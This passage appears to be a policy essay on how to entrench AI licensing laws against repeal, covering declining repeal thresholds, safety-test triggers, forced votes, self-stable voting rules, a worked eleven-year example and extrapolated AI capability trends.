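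### A threshold that falls over time

The US Constitution once protected a rule from amendment until a fixed date. It barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment of that clause until then. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The protection ended as planned, after shielding the trade for about twenty years.

A repeal threshold could fall in steps instead of all at once. Two reasons to lower it are that people who never voted on the rule gradually replace those who did, and that legislators learn whether the rule works. Anthropic did the opposite with its trust, whose protection was meant to grow over time.

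The steps also bring back the problem Kydland and Prescott described. If safeguards take two years to build, developers who expect repeal in year seven may stop building them in year five. Gersen adds that when companies treat a law as temporary, legislators may learn little from the companies' behaviour about how a permanent law would work.

### Repeal after a safety test

A constitution could require a two-thirds vote to repeal a licensing law until an expert body certified that a stated danger had passed, and a simple majority after that. The Voting Rights Act similarly let a county stop seeking federal approval for changes to its voting rules once it proved to a court that it had kept a clean record for ten years.

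Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators write triggers into AI laws now, so that stricter duties begin automatically when models reach set levels of capability. Legislators could still change these laws by ordinary vote. Under conditional repeal, a trigger determines how many votes they need to repeal a law.

Drafting the test is the main difficulty. If no model could pass it, the rule would become an eternity clause in practice, and if the test went out of date, it could lower the threshold for repeal too early. A county's record helps a court predict how that county will behave, but a test of today's AI models is much less useful for predicting how next year's will behave. An industry that controlled the certifying body could also obtain the lower threshold without winning an election.

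### A duty to vote

In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill that would have forced Congress to consider proposals for reforming federal agencies. As Gersen describes it:

1. The president would review a group of agencies on a fixed schedule and send recommendations to Congress.
2. The responsible committees would have one year to act on them.
3. If they didn't, the recommendations would go automatically to a vote in each house.

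This would keep an AI law from expiring because legislators failed to act, as the assault weapons ban did. Legislators would have to vote in public on any changes, and the law would stay in force if they rejected them all.

But a legislature can ignore a duty it has imposed on itself. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each national emergency. Congress held no vote on ending one until 2019. In March 2025 the House decided that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for certain emergencies, which kept members from forcing a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. A duty to vote therefore needs a penalty for ignoring it, but if the penalty is that the law expires, the risks of a sunset clause return.

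### Which voting rules would a society keep?

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) studies when people would vote to change their own voting rules. In its model, people know how likely they are to want change, but not which future proposals they will support. Those more likely to want change tend to prefer a lower voting threshold for passing it.

The model describes a constitution by two numbers, the votes needed to pass a proposal and the votes needed to change that first number. A constitution is "self-stable" if no alternative to the first number could win enough votes to replace it. Suppose repealing an AI law takes 67 votes out of 100, and 55 members would rather it took 51. If a simple majority can change the requirement, those 55 will lower it, but if changing it also takes 67 votes, it will last.

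California's two-thirds requirement for local school bonds was unstable because a statewide measure could change it by simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote. Barbera and Jackson prove that when a society uses the same threshold for ordinary decisions and for changing that threshold, there may be no self-stable choice, meaning one that would survive a vote to replace it. If the two thresholds can differ, a self-stable pair always exists. But a high enough threshold for change can protect almost any rule, so a rule's stability doesn't show that it is worth keeping.

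### Regulating while learning

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator that must set limits on a technology while its developer privately learns how dangerous it is. The developer always wants to go further than the regulator would at the same level of confidence, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer might discover. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

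They propose a fixed fee for taking part, no extra charge for each further step, and a hard limit on development. Below the limit, a developer that receives bad news can stop, and the regulator would want to stop whenever the developer does. At the limit, the developer must stop even if it has become more optimistic. If there were no limit, years without a disaster could make the developer just confident enough to continue when the regulator would not, and the possible losses would have no upper bound.

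If the regulator also learns, the limit should change, but only as the regulator's own beliefs change. This favours letting officials raise or lower a compute limit as evidence arrives, rather than changing it on a fixed date. However, the model has a single developer, so it leaves out races between companies. It also assumes that the regulator pursues its aims honestly, which supporters of entrenchment doubt.

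### A licensing law over eleven years

Suppose a constitution contains a law requiring licences for frontier models. Repeal takes two-thirds of the legislature for the first six years, three-fifths for the next four, and a simple majority afterwards. Changing this schedule takes the same vote as repeal, but a simple majority can strengthen the law at any time. The legislature has 100 members, and elections take place at the end of every second year.

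| Case | Votes for repeal | Earliest repeal |
|---|---|---|
| The law proves needless at the end of year two | 67 or more | At once |
| | 60 to 66 | Start of year seven, four years later |
| | 51 to 59 | Start of year eleven, eight years later |
| A captured majority wants repeal at the end of year three | 55 | Start of year eleven, seven years later |
| The danger grows in year eleven | 51 | At once |

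In the first case, the design works well only if almost everyone recognizes the mistake. With 34 allies, a company that profits from the licences could keep them until year seven. In the second case, voters get four elections to remove the captured majority. But that majority could still cut the licensing agency's budget by ordinary vote, which might give the industry most of what it wanted.

The law blocks repeal by 55 members whether they have learned that it is useless or are repaying donors. A safety test would help by letting a simple majority repeal the law early if experts found licences unnecessary. A majority serving donors would then also have to capture the experts.

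The third case is the worst for supporters, because the protection weakens on fixed dates and so runs out just as the danger grows. The rule could let the legislature restart the schedule by a two-thirds vote, but 34 members could block that. It would be safer to require a finding that the danger has not grown before each step down, but this would give the experts more power over voters.

### Elections and the speed of AI

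If Congress first voted for a repeal in February 2027, a second vote after the next election could not happen until January 2029. AI systems could change a great deal in that time. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In May 2026 it put this length at 16 hours or more for one model and considered measurements beyond that unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that the length doubles about every four months. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

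| Wait | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Two years (a term of the US House) | About 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work | About 170 hours, or one month |
| Four years (a US presidential term) | About 65,000 hours, or 33 years | About 1,900 hours, or 11 months |

Both columns start from 16 hours. Neither trend has to continue, and the 33-year figure mostly shows how quickly such an extrapolation becomes implausible. But even at the slower rate, legislators would be judging much more capable systems at the second vote than at the first. The delay would therefore make a second vote on whether to keep licensing better informed. But it is far too long for correcting a test that has stopped working, so it should apply to repeal and not to technical updates, which an agency could make within limits set by the legislature.
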